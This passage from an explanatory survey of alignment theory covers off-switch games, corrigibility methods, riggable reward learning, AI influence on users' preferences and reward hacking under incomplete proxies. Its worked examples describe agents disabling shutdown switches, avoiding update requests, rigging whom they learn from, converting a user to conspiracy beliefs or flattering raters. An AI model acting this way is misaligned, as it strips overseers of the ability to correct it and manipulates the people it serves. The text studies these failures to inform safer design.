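In all these models, the robot bypasses the human when it calculates that doing so is better for the human, so the calculation has to be right. Suppose the action still has a 20% chance of being worth −20, but the robot's prior, its belief before seeing any evidence, gives this outcome zero probability. The robot then values acting at 10 and waiting at 10 − 10e, so it acts at once if the human ever makes mistakes. Acting is actually worth 4 on average, whereas waiting for a human who makes no mistakes would be worth 8. Seeing the human reach for the switch doesn't change the robot's belief, because a possibility with a prior probability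 of zero stays at zero after any evidence, so the robot attributes the attempt to human error.

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, constructed a game in which a single sign error makes a robot ignore human orders. The robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of robots, a programming error makes the −50 look like +54, so the risky action always seems better and the robot always takes it. As a result, 5% of games end in a loss of 50. Even if every other game earned the maximum of 2, the average would be −0.6. Adding an off switch doesn't help if the faulty robot decides for itself whether to obey it.

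Learning won't necessarily correct such errors. Everitt and colleagues point out that the agent never observes the true reward, so it cannot learn from data how people's behaviour relates to that reward. The designer has to specify the relationship, and may get it wrong. In *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, Neth (2025) adds that an agent might not value learning, and that one that does might still not learn people's actual preferences.

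An agent can also learn from people without letting them decide. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the switch is the only source of information in their model. With another source, the robot might disable the switch, find out what the human wants, and then choose. If finding out lowers the payoff by c in the example above, this plan is worth 8 − c, which is better than waiting for a fallible human whenever c is less than 12e.

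Eliezer Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, turned this possibility into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. The blog article *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates it with an AI that is meant to learn what people want but has a flawed learning rule, so whatever it learns, it will end up making paperclips in people's favourite colour. Its uncertainty about the colour gives it no reason to accept shutdown, because it can resist, ask about the colour and then make the paperclips.

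The article also relays an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote *The Off-Switch Game*. Russell replied that an agent that starts with a weak prior and gradually converges would let people switch it off, for the reasons in the original model. He also argued that a rule for learning values is real progress over writing the values down, just as an algorithm for computing square roots is better than guessing them. Yudkowsky agreed about the progress but argued that an agent with a wrong rule would resist shutdown when it matters most, while an agent with a perfect rule would not need an off switch. Who is right depends on whether the designer can make the prior broad enough to include the true reward, or something close to it.

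Some evidence suggests that a broader model helps. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) found that a robot whose model omits features the human cares about obeys too little, while one with extra, irrelevant features obeys more and still does better than a robot that obeys blindly. The paper also describes a way to detect missing features. A suitably designed robot should nearly always obey its first order, so if it would disobey that order under its current model, the model is probably missing features and the robot should fall back on obedience. Carey replies that a safeguard against some kinds of modelling error leaves the agent exposed to the others.

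Thorstad thinks these worries need more support before they can justify fears of catastrophe. An agent that fails to do exactly what people want may still heed an emphatic warning. It would ignore one only if it were badly confused or largely indifferent to what people want. *The Veto Variable* (2026) is more pessimistic and holds that agents will usually treat their goal as settled, though it offers this as a conjecture, with alternatives it has not ruled out.

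### Shutdown without the right beliefs

A designer might instead try to make the agent accept correction even when its beliefs are wrong. In Carey's game, hard-coding the robot to obey the off switch restores a positive average result, 0.9, because the human can order the safe action and switch off any robot that disobeys. But if there is a route that avoids the place where the switch works, a faulty robot will take it.

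Rewarding the agent for shutting down creates other problems. If the reward is large, even an agent with no fault shuts itself down and achieves nothing. If the reward exactly matches what the agent would have received by carrying on, even a tiny gain or loss from avoiding the switch determines whether it does so.

Thornley proposes training agents that have no preference between a longer and a shorter run, and compare only outcomes of the same length. Such an agent would not give anything up to prolong its run. Thorstad describes gridworld experiments by Cullen and colleagues in which agents learned to choose run lengths at random and to collect nearly as many coins as possible within each length. The drawback is that such an agent is just as likely to choose a short run when a longer one would let it collect far more coins.

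*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) starts with an existing reward and changes how the agent evaluates accepting an update. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 10 for reaching a target. On the way, it must cross a tile that triggers a shutdown request half the time. It can first take a detour, which reduces its reward by 1, to press a button that disables these requests. The agent earns 10 if it heads straight for the target and refuses any request, 9 if it uses the button, and 5 on average if it heads straight there and accepts requests. If the designer forbids refusals, the agent uses the button. If the designer rewards acceptance enough, the agent walks back and forth over the tile to trigger more requests.

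Hudson's method splits each action into a version that accepts updates and one that refuses them. Both earn what the agent predicts the action would achieve if it refused updates, and the accepting version also earns a small bonus. With a bonus of 0.1, going straight to the target scores 10.1 if the agent accepts updates and 10 if it refuses, while the button routes score 9.1 and 9. The agent receives this reward as soon as it chooses and maximises only immediate reward, so it has no future reward to protect.

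Hudson proved that the method works for any reward function that does not directly reward keeping the agent's goal unchanged, and that it does not reduce performance before the first update request. The performance comparison assumes that the agent's goal affects the world only through its actions. In a gridworld with an authorised and an unauthorised shutdown signal, agents trained with the method usually disabled only the unauthorised one. Agents trained with the ordinary reward, with bonuses for updates, or with hard-coded acceptance almost never did. The method does not discourage agents from blocking updates when doing so loses no reward, and an agent may do damage before anyone asks it to stop.

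### Choosing whom to ask

An agent that learns its reward while it acts can influence its objective in a less obvious way, by choosing which evidence to collect. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. Banking is easier to succeed at, so the child earns 10 after adopting the banker reward but only 1 after adopting the doctor reward.

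A learning process is riggable if the agent's choices can change the reward it will learn on average. Suppose the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor". The child can then choose a career by choosing which parent to ask, and it asks the mother to get the answer "banker".

In an unriggable process, the agent's choices cannot change that average. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other parent. Then the chance of each career is one half, whichever parent the child asks.

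A process is uninfluenceable if facts outside the agent's control determine the reward and the agent's actions can only reveal those facts. This would be true if the parents always agreed on a career but the child didn't yet know which one. The case of independent parents does not meet this stricter condition, because if the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child's reward depends on which parent it asks.

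Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. Armstrong and colleagues also proved a partial converse, that any unriggable process has the same average rewards as some uninfluenceable one if the set of possible worlds is large enough. The matching rewards can look strange. With independent parents, the reward in the world where both would say "banker" is 1.5 times the banker reward minus half the doctor reward. In the worlds where they would disagree, it is half the banker reward plus half the doctor reward. A child who hears "banker" from one parent can't tell whether the other would agree, and the rewards for those two cases average to the banker reward.

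Riggable processes can lead the agent to give up reward without gaining anything. Suppose asking the mother reduces the reward by 1 point under both careers. In the riggable case, the child still asks her, because that yields 10 − 1 = 9 while asking the father yields 1. But if both choices are judged by the same reward, whichever it is, asking the mother scores 1 point less. Armstrong and colleagues call this sacrificing reward with certainty, meaning that the agent follows a policy that is guaranteed to do worse than another by every reward it might end up learning.

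They proved that a learning process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its rewards would make the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces each reward function with another while preserving weighted averages, for example by exchanging the banker and doctor rewards. The best policy for a riggable process may therefore avoid this sacrifice with the present rewards, but not under some relabelling of them. The best policy for an unriggable process never sacrifices reward with certainty.

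An agent can still manipulate an unriggable process, as in this chess example. A coin toss decides whether the agent plays white or black, and it is rewarded if its side wins. Before the toss, the agent can swap the rewards so that it is rewarded if the other side wins. The reward for a white win and the reward for a black win each have a probability of one half whether or not the agent swaps them, so the process is unriggable. The agent swaps them anyway, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

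### The three mistakes in the gridworld

Armstrong and colleagues tested the career example with Q-learning on a small grid. Money, representing banking, is one square north of the agent's starting point, and a stethoscope, representing medicine, is one square south. The father is one square west and the mother two squares east. The banker reward gives 10 for collecting the money, the doctor reward gives 1 for collecting the stethoscope, and both subtract 0.1 for each step. Until the agent asks a parent, it receives an equal mixture of the two rewards.

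The researchers took the mother's answer as correct. They compared a standard agent, which adopts the answer of whichever parent it visits first, with an agent that treats the mother's answer as its reward whether or not it visits her.

In one test, the mother always said "banker" and the father always said "doctor". The agent whose reward was tied to the mother's answer learned to go straight to the money, earning 9.9. The standard agent first walked to the mother and back, earning 9.5. Her answer was entirely predictable after training, but the standard agent's reward would change only if it asked her. Its detour is the certain sacrifice described in the theorem, since going straight to the money is better under both rewards.

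When both parents always said "doctor", the standard agent avoided asking, because a visit to either parent would have replaced its mixed reward with the much lower doctor reward. It went straight to the money, which it valued at 4.9 (half of 10, minus 0.1). Under the correct reward, it earned −0.1. The other agent collected the stethoscope and earned 0.9.

When the parents' answers were independent, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected to earn 9.7 half the time and 0.7 the other half, an average of 5.2. But in half of all cases the mother would have disagreed, and the agent then collected the wrong object and earned −0.3 by the correct reward, which lowered its true average to 2.45. The agent tied to the mother's answer walked further to ask her and averaged 5.0. The standard agent's learning process was unriggable here, but that was not enough to make it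 ask the right parent.

### Asking what would have happened

The better-behaved agent is an example of counterfactual reward learning, which can make any learning process uninfluenceable. Armstrong and colleagues explain the idea with an envelope. If a designer tells an agent to maximise the reward that somebody wrote in an envelope an hour ago, the agent cannot affect what the envelope contains. If the designer instead specifies the reward that the envelope will contain in an hour, the agent can write its own. The designer could also specify the reward that the envelope would have contained in an hour if nobody had switched the agent on. The agent could still write in the envelope, but this would not change the reward it was told to maximise.

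In the general method, the designer picks a default policy, and the agent's reward is whatever the learning process would have produced if the agent had followed that policy. In the gridworld, the default was to walk straight to the mother, so her answer counted as correct. If the default had been to walk to the father, his answer would have counted instead. The method prevents the agent from choosing whose answer counts, but the designer still has to choose that person well.

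The agent also has to work out what would have happened under a policy it isn't following. Everitt and colleagues note that this can take a lot of computation, and that the agent needs to have learned how people generate their feedback. The method also doesn't rule out harmful ways of gathering information. An agent that cannot change the answer may still have an incentive to learn it sooner, and might interrogate the user to get it.

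A greater drawback is that designers lose much of their freedom to correct the agent later. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a learning process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. People choose modifications partly in response to what the agent does, so its actions can affect which reward it ends up with. To prevent this, designers have to fix the rules in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent". Armstrong and colleagues suggest looking for processes that are almost unriggable but easier to modify, without describing one.

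A counterfactual agent may also ignore a correction that its own work prompted. Suppose the mother would have said "banker", but changes her mind after the agent reports that the banks are laying off staff. Under the default policy she would never have seen the report, so the agent still pursues money.

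## Which preferences should count when the agent can change them?

The child in the career example could rig the outcome by choosing which parent to ask, but couldn't change what either parent thought. Many AI systems can change what people think and want. A tutoring program may leave a student fascinated by a subject that used to bore them, and a video site may leave its viewers wanting more of whatever it has been showing. When the reward is supposed to reflect the judgement of someone the system has changed, the designer must decide whether to go by what that person wanted beforehand, what they want now, or what they would have wanted without the system.

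### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Carroll and colleagues describe such cases with a dynamic-reward MDP (DR-MDP). It includes both the state of the world, s, and the person's cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how they would rate the agent's actions, including beliefs and moods. Each action can change both. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, R_θ, which also applies to actions taken while the person is in a different cognitive state. For instance, someone sober may have firm views on what an assistant should let them do when drunk.

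A DR-MDP is normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. In one example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob or do nothing. If it shows them, Bob is a believer at the next step, and if it does nothing, he returns to his original views. Bob's ratings depend on which views he holds:

| | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
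|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Converted Bob | −100 | +100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. Converted Bob wants it always to show them, so no policy is best for both.

The agent can gain by changing Bob's views even under a rule that may seem fair, which scores each step by his views at that step and adds up the scores. Over H steps, doing nothing scores 10H. Showing conspiracy theories every time scores −100 at the first step and 100 at each later one, a total of 100(H − 2). With two steps, that is 0, compared with 20 for doing nothing. With three, it is 100 compared with 30, so the best policy converts Bob. Recommender systems that use reinforcement learning to maximise clicks have roughly this objective, because each click reflects the user's state of mind at that moment.

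Carroll and colleagues proved a more general result for deterministic problems in which the person has two cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. If the agent can get more reward per step on average after the change than it ever could without the change, causing it becomes worthwhile over a long enough horizon, however much the person objects beforehand.

A defender of this objective could reply that if conversion is so bad, original Bob should give it a much lower rating. But converted Bob could then raise his own ratings, and neither would have a reason to stop. Adding the ratings makes sense only if both Bobs use the same scale.

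The total can even favour something that the person never wants. Suppose someone at first rates inaction at 5 and influence at 0, but after being influenced rates inaction at 25 and influence at 20. The person prefers inaction by 5 points both before and after the influence. Yet over three steps inaction earns 15, while influencing the person twice and then doing nothing earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45.

Bob's numbers also fit a more sympathetic case. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She hates the nudges while she is tired but is glad of them once she is energised. Many people would favour Bob's original preferences but Diana's energised ones. The two problems are mathematically identical, so no formula that uses only the numbers can make both choices. The designer also has to judge which preference changes are good.

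### The reluctant poet

Another approach is to score everything by the preferences the person had at the start, so that the agent gains nothing directly by changing them. This protects Bob if the designer collects his ratings while he holds his original views. But if he is already a believer by then, the best policy keeps him one, and converts him again if he returns to his old views. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Collecting new ratings periodically may not help, because a person whose views the agent has locked in may ask for more of the same.

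An agent that serves someone's initial preferences may change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he dislikes it and rates each further step at −10. An agent that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, however unhappy he becomes. In similar examples, the later ratings can be arbitrarily low.

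Carroll and colleagues count this outcome as undesirable, which is disputable because Derek knew that poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. The example still shows that fixing the reward in advance doesn't remove influence incentives, which exist when every best policy makes the person's preferences develop differently than they would have if the agent had done nothing. The agent doesn't have to aim at the change, and Derek's dislike of poetry is a side effect of giving him what he asked for.

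### Eight objectives

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of scoring a policy when preferences can change. In the table, "reachable" preferences are those the person would come to have under at least one policy.

| Objective | What it maximises | Why it appeals | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each step's score by the person's preferences at that step | The person living through a moment seems the best judge of it | Converts Bob if there are at least three steps |
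| Final reward | Every step's score by the person's preferences at the end | People often judge better in hindsight | Converts Bob even if there is only one step |
| Initial reward | Every step's score by the person's preferences at the start | The agent gains nothing directly by changing preferences | Locks in old preferences and makes Derek a poet |
| Natural-shifts reward | Each step's score by the preferences the person would have had by then without the agent | Leaves room for personal growth | Can't improve on that growth, and still makes Derek a poet |
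| Constrained real-time reward | Real-time reward, using only policies that leave the development of preferences unchanged | Rules out influence altogether | Rules out good influence too, and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The current step's score by current preferences | The agent ignores any future gain from influence | Chooses clickbait, and can't plan ahead |
| Privileged reward | Every step's score by one reward function that the designer picks | Works if the designer picks well | Someone has to pick, and the best policy may still change the person |
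| ParetoUD | Benefit to all reachable preferences, using only policies that each of them rates at least as high as inaction | No version of the person loses | Often permits only inaction |

Final reward gives the agent the most freedom to influence people, because it does not count their earlier objections. If the system shows Bob a conspiracy theory in a single step, he comes to believe it and rates that step at +100, compared with +10 if the system does nothing. Standard RLHF resembles this objective in that people judge a reply after reading it, so a chatbot may get higher ratings by flattering or misleading them.

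These comparisons with real training methods are idealised because they assume that the system can infer a person's cognitive state from observations, that preferences change in the same way in different people, and that training covers all the relevant cases. If these assumptions fail, the learned reward is an arbitrary mixture of judgements by different people in different moods. Carroll and colleagues see no reason to expect this mixture to strike the right balance.

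### Looking further ahead, or less far

Designers can also change how many steps ahead the agent plans, but the effect on influence is hard to predict. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, changing someone's preferences takes two steps, each with a reward of −10. The agent then receives rewards of 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each step. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. An agent that plans one step ahead can't change the person's preferences, and one that plans two to five steps ahead would get less reward from changing them than from doing nothing. At six steps, influence gives a total reward of 10 and inaction gives 6. Influence remains the better choice until the agent plans 16 steps ahead, when it gives 15 and inaction gives 16.

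A longer horizon therefore gives the agent time for more kinds of influence, gives the gains from influence more time to outweigh any initial loss of reward, and makes the agent account for long-term harm. A designer who finds unwanted influence with a horizon of ten steps could remove it by shortening the horizon to five or lengthening it to 16.

With clickbait, a short horizon makes things worse. A misleading headline earns more reward now than ordinary news, but it leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations, which lowers later rewards. An agent that plans only one step ahead doesn't account for that later loss, so it chooses clickbait whenever the user is still likely to click. An agent that plans further ahead mostly chooses news. Avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for trying longer horizons. However, a system that plans far enough ahead to avoid clickbait may also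 be able to find ways to addict its users.

It can be hard to tell how far ahead a system is planning. A recommender may choose one video at a time but base each choice on how long it predicts the user will keep watching that session. If its developers repeatedly retrain it on the results and its predictions become accurate, it will converge on the policy that a long-term planner would choose.

### Requiring every version of the person to agree

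ParetoUD, the last objective in the table, is meant to allow good influence without specifying in advance which influence is good. It limits the agent to policies whose expected total reward is at least as high as that of inaction under every reachable reward function. Carroll and colleagues call this property unambiguous desirability. Among the policies that have it, the agent must choose one that no other could improve on for one version of the person without being worse for another.

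Over three steps, original Bob scores inaction at 30. His score drops to −80 if the system shows him a conspiracy theory even once, so he vetoes every policy except inaction. Converted Bob scores inaction at −300, but this doesn't change the result because the test checks only whether a policy is worse than inaction, not whether inaction itself is bad.

The result depends on what counts as inaction. If the system were already showing Bob conspiracy theories and the designer treated continuing to do so as inaction, the Bob who came to believe them would veto any attempt to stop.

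The test does sometimes permit action. Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher, and every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is worst. An AI system may then encourage either career, but the test doesn't determine which.

The test can also permit influence that many people would find questionable. Charlie wants to drink two units of water a day, but he always drinks one less than his target. An AI system can raise his target to three by making him anxious about dehydration, so that he drinks two. This policy passes the test, even though Charlie's rating of his own situation falls from −1 to −5. Carroll and colleagues mark it as hard to assess.

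Kanwal and Tran (*Constructive Alignment*, 2026) expect that the test would often recommend inaction in practice. Carroll and colleagues agree that it is very conservative, and suggest that if no action passes, the designer should perhaps ask whether to build the system at all.

For some systems, inaction is also hard to define. A recommender has to show something. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat ordinary news as the default, a choice they call somewhat arbitrary. The natural-shifts and constrained objectives depend on this default.

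### Acceptable help and influence budgets

Carroll and colleagues doubt that any definition of the best policy will settle these cases, but they think AI systems may still be able to help people whose preferences change. People help friends and children whose preferences change without a theory of which preferences should count. Societies also make collective decisions even though theorems rule out a perfect way to combine different people's preferences. AI assistants might likewise learn to make trade-offs that people find acceptable. This approach needs no baseline of inaction, but it does need a judge of acceptable trade-offs whom the agent can't easily influence.

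Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences. The designer chooses a baseline policy for comparison. At each step t, Δ(t) is the distance between the preferences the person would be expected to have under the agent's policy and under the baseline. A policy is acceptable only if

Δ(0) + Δ(1) + … + Δ(T) ≤ B, and Δ(t) ≤ δ at every step

where B is the influence budget and δ is a cap on each step.

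Suppose a tutoring program raises a student's interest in mathematics by 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the increase lasts. Each step then adds 0.1 to the total, so a budget of 5 runs out after 50 steps, even if the program stopped influencing the student long before. To stay within the budget for longer, the program would have to let the interest fade. A fixed budget therefore discourages lasting changes, including good ones, unless they would also have happened under the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest that in education the baseline could be a human tutor, so only the difference between the program's effect and the tutor's would count.

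The formula's second condition limits the distance from the baseline, not the speed of change as Kanwal and Tran intend, so a sudden shift smaller than δ would pass. The formula also compares averages, so a policy that was equally likely to push someone towards either of two opposite extremes could use none of the budget. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would detect such a policy because it compares the full range of possible outcomes.

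A budget limits the size of a change regardless of its direction. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites research in which brief conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. Under a budget, this change would count as much as an equal shift towards conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge the related problem that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where people's existing preferences involve harm, such as addiction or discrimination.

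They combine the budget with other constraints. One is that the person should not regret what happened when judging it by their preferences at the end. On its own, this constraint would have the same weakness as final reward, because an agent could satisfy it by persuading the person to approve.

All of this requires measuring people's preferences and predicting how they would have developed without the agent's influence. Carroll and colleagues assume that the designer already knows both, and argue that the problems they describe would remain even then. In practice, a person who answers the same question differently a month later may have changed their mind or may just be inconsistent. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), an empirical study of people's moral preferences over time, concludes that methods based on people's choices are poor at identifying how and why those preferences change.

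### Users who push back

People can also try to influence the system. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users who know what is good for them but don't always act on it. The rational part of a user's mind decides whether to engage with a recommendation, and an impulsive part determines how long they stay. The recommender maximises the time users spend.

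In one of Shirali's examples, someone opens a music service at work to hear calm music, but a favourite singer would distract them and hold their attention for longer. If they always accept the singer's music, the service has no reason to play anything else. They can steer it towards calm music by refusing the singer's, but then they miss music they would have enjoyed a little.

If other listeners' habits push the service strongly enough towards the singer, refusing is worthwhile only for users who look further ahead than

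r(calm) / (r(calm) − r(singer))

interactions, where r is the user's reward. (For a user with discount factor γ, Shirali measures how far they look ahead as 1 / (1 − γ).) If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, the threshold is 5 interactions. If the singer is worth 9.5, it is 20, because the user gains less from each improved recommendation. More short-sighted users accept the singer's music every time, and the service gets what it wants.

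A signal that slightly lowers the user's payoff can make steering easier. Suppose the service adds a "not interested" button that lowers the user's payoff by 1 with each press, and calm music holds their attention for half as long as the singer does. The threshold then falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. Users can press the button to show what they want and still listen to the singer some of the time.

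Shirali's model doesn't need a baseline of no influence, but it assumes that the recommender knows how each type of user behaves, that users know their own true interests, and that those interests stay fixed throughout a session. The model therefore covers people who struggle to act on their preferences, but not people whose preferences the system has changed, such as the converted Bob, who would use the button to get rid of ordinary news.

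### Assistants that hold a population back

Lock-in could also affect a whole society if most people used assistants that had learned their past values. Tomašev and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, model this with three quantities: a user's values V, the assistant's picture of those values M, and the values E that would serve the user best under current social conditions. Leaving out the influence of other people, the values change at each step as follows:

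change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is the strength of the assistant's influence, w is how quickly the user learns from conditions, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture of the user. If conditions drift at a constant speed v, the user ends up lagging behind them by

v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's default settings (v = 0.002, α = 0.1, λ = 0.1 and w = 0.05), the lag is 0.08. Without the assistant's influence it would be 0.04, and with an α of 0.4 it would be 0.2. Faster updating reduces the lag, to 0.05 if λ is raised to 0.4 and α stays at 0.1.

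Users in the model rely on their assistant as long as it agrees with them, even if both are out of date. In one simulation, after conditions changed suddenly and drastically, a population with an α of 0.1 recovered quickly, while one with an α of 0.5 remained badly adapted and kept using its assistants heavily.

The effect compounds if social conditions also depend on what people value, for instance because institutions follow public opinion. If institutions adjust to people's values as quickly as people learn from conditions, society changes at half the pace that outside forces alone would produce, even without AI influence. The pace falls to a third with the default settings and to a sixth with an α of 0.4. Tomašev and colleagues call this double stagnation.

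They also proved that under steady drift the total error always grows with α, so no fixed level of influence is better than none. The model's assumptions almost guarantee this result, because the assistant's influence only pulls people towards their past values. An assistant that told its users about new circumstances would instead increase w, which would reduce the lag.

Tomašev and colleagues propose an assistant that weakens its influence when the user falls behind current conditions and restores it once the user catches up. In their simulations, this worked best when the assistant also updated its picture of the user faster during the change. But to detect that a user has fallen behind, the assistant needs E, the values that suit the new conditions. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim that these values are morally right, and they note that people may sometimes have a duty to resist social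 change. The designer of such an assistant would have to decide when people have that duty, which is the same choice that the privileged-reward objective requires.

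## What happens to the things the designer leaves out of the objective?

A designer who has decided whose preferences should count still has to turn them into a reward, and will almost certainly leave something out. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares rewards with contracts. Economists and lawyers have long accepted that contracts are rarely complete, because people drafting them can't foresee every situation, extra clauses take time and money to write, and a court can't enforce a term that nobody can verify. Reward designers face similar limits, and some leave gaps on purpose because they expect to revise the reward later.

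Leaving something out of the objective does no harm if the agent has no reason to affect it. But if the agent can get more reward by using up something the reward doesn't count, it will do so, and the damage depends on how much it can use up.

### Trading away what the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by L attributes, and people would like more of each. The proxy reward depends on only J of them (J < L). Resources are limited, so the attributes can't all be high at once. The agent changes the world gradually, raising the proxy as far as resources allow.

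Their example is a recommender system with four attributes: ad revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true reward is the sum of the four. Users' attention and screen space are limited, so the model caps the sum of the attributes' squares at 100. Well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

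Suppose no attribute can fall below zero, and the system starts with little revenue or engagement but plenty of diversity and well-being, at (1, 1, 7, 7). If the agent raises revenue and engagement together and takes equally from the other two, it passes through these states:

| State | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7) | 2 | 16 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |
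| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0) | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At first the incomplete proxy works well, because revenue and engagement are scarce and the agent can increase them with little loss elsewhere. After (5, 5, 5, 5), each further gain in the proxy lowers the true reward. The final stretch adds only 0.14 to the proxy and reduces the true reward by 1.86. A designer who watched only the proxy would see steady improvement.

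Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the state settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to raise the proxy. Here the minimum is zero, and the true reward ends only a little below where it started.

### When the loss has no limit

A stronger theorem gives conditions under which optimising any incomplete proxy makes people arbitrarily worse off. One condition is that, for every value u, the set of possible states with true reward at least u is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, if the agent pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is impossible or bad. The other condition is that an omitted attribute can fall low enough. For any u, however low, there is a threshold such that, if the attribute can fall below it, optimising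 the proxy eventually brings the true reward down to u or lower.

A case with two attributes, a and b, shows how the conditions work. Suppose resources require a + b ≤ 0, and the true reward is

−e^(−a) − e^(−b)

so that each extra unit of an attribute is worth less than the one before. The proxy counts only a. At (0, 0) the true reward is −2. Moving three units from b to a lowers it to −20.1, and moving five lowers it to −148.4. If b can't fall below −3, the loss stops at −20.1. For the agent to bring the true reward below −100, b must be able to fall to about −4.6.

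If the true reward is instead 2a + b, moving a unit from b to a always gains two points and loses one, so an agent that maximises a keeps making people better off. The compactness condition fails because the agent can continue forever without reaching a bad state. A proxy that counted only b would still do harm, so without compactness some incomplete proxies are safe, but not necessarily all.

Diminishing returns are common, so the compactness condition is plausible for many things people value. The lower-bound condition is harder to judge. Most real attributes have a minimum, but its practical importance depends on how bad life is there. The theorem also doesn't establish how soon the harm begins, and in the recommender example the agent did a lot of good before it did harm.

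### Effort that nobody checks

Economists found a related problem in how employers pay people. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give an example from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 work on jobs with several tasks. If a school pays teachers by their students' test scores, the teachers spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may work better. Similarly, a designer may do better to reward a measurable task less strongly when it competes with something the designer can't measure.

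Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this to AI. Their agent divides a limited amount of effort among several aspects of quality, only some of which are evaluated. Training makes the agent respond partly to the evaluation and partly to what the designer values. Under these assumptions, they prove that the agent never puts more effort into an unevaluated aspect than would be best, usually puts in less, and always produces less total value than it could.

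The loss can be small, though. Suppose an agent has 100 units of effort for two equally important aspects, and the quality of each is the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 50 and 50, for a total quality of 14.1. If only one aspect is evaluated and the agent gives the unevaluated one half as much weight, it splits its effort 80 and 20, and the total is 13.4, about 5% lower. If it ignored the unevaluated aspect, the total would be 10. The model also assumes that effort on one aspect never improves another, which is often false. A programmer who writes clearer code to pass a review may also make the code easier to maintain.

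Wang and Huang argue that the problem gets worse as agents use more tools, because designers have to check how tools work together as well as how each works alone. If half of all pairs of tools interact, an agent with ten tools has about 33 aspects to check, and one with 100 tools has 2,575. If designers can evaluate three aspects per tool, their coverage falls from 92% to 12%. But harm may not grow at the same rate, because many of the unchecked interactions may hardly matter.

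### Leaving the rest alone, or changing the proxy in time

The designer can prevent the losses in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model by forbidding the agent to change any attribute that the proxy omits. If the proxy values the other attributes correctly, every gain in the proxy is then an equal gain in the true reward. But this restriction may leave the agent little room to improve anything. At (1, 1, 7, 7), the recommender has no spare resources, so it can't improve the total without changing diversity or well-being. From (1, 1, 5, 5), it could reach (5, 5, 5, 5) without changing either. The agent also needs a way to identify the omitted attributes, and the designer may have omitted them because nobody could list or measure them.

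The designer can instead keep updating the proxy. This guarantees nothing if the agent is wasteful, since it could destroy a lot of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before anyone intervened. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient agent, which reduces an omitted attribute only to free resources for those in the proxy. The designer then chooses the attributes with the highest sensitivity, which is the amount they add to the true reward per unit of resources used. In the recommender example, an attribute with value s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, this is 0.5 for revenue and engagement and about 0.07 for the other two, so the designers' choice of revenue and engagement follows this rule.

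Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that with this choice, any sufficiently small change that raises the proxy also raises the true reward. The designer has to update the proxy or stop the agent before it leaves the region where this holds, so a faster agent needs more frequent checks. Suppose the recommender raises revenue and engagement by 1 each per hour. The true reward peaks at 20 after four hours, when all four sensitivities are equal, and the designer should then switch the system off. A designer who checks every hour can do this, but one who first checks after six hours finds that the true reward has fallen back to 16.

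Combining the two remedies guarantees that the agent approaches the best possible state if returns diminish and the constraint has a suitable shape. At each update, the proxy includes the most and least sensitive attributes, and the agent leaves the others unchanged. From (1, 1, 7, 7), it could first balance revenue against diversity to reach (5, 1, 5, 7), worth 18, and then balance engagement against well-being to reach a state worth 20.

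These guarantees hold only if the designer knows what people care about most at each moment and can put it in the proxy. A company that can't measure well-being, for example, can't add it to the reward even when it has become scarce. The agent must also not interfere with the updates, which raises the same difficulties as the off-switch game.

### Preserving the ability to do other things

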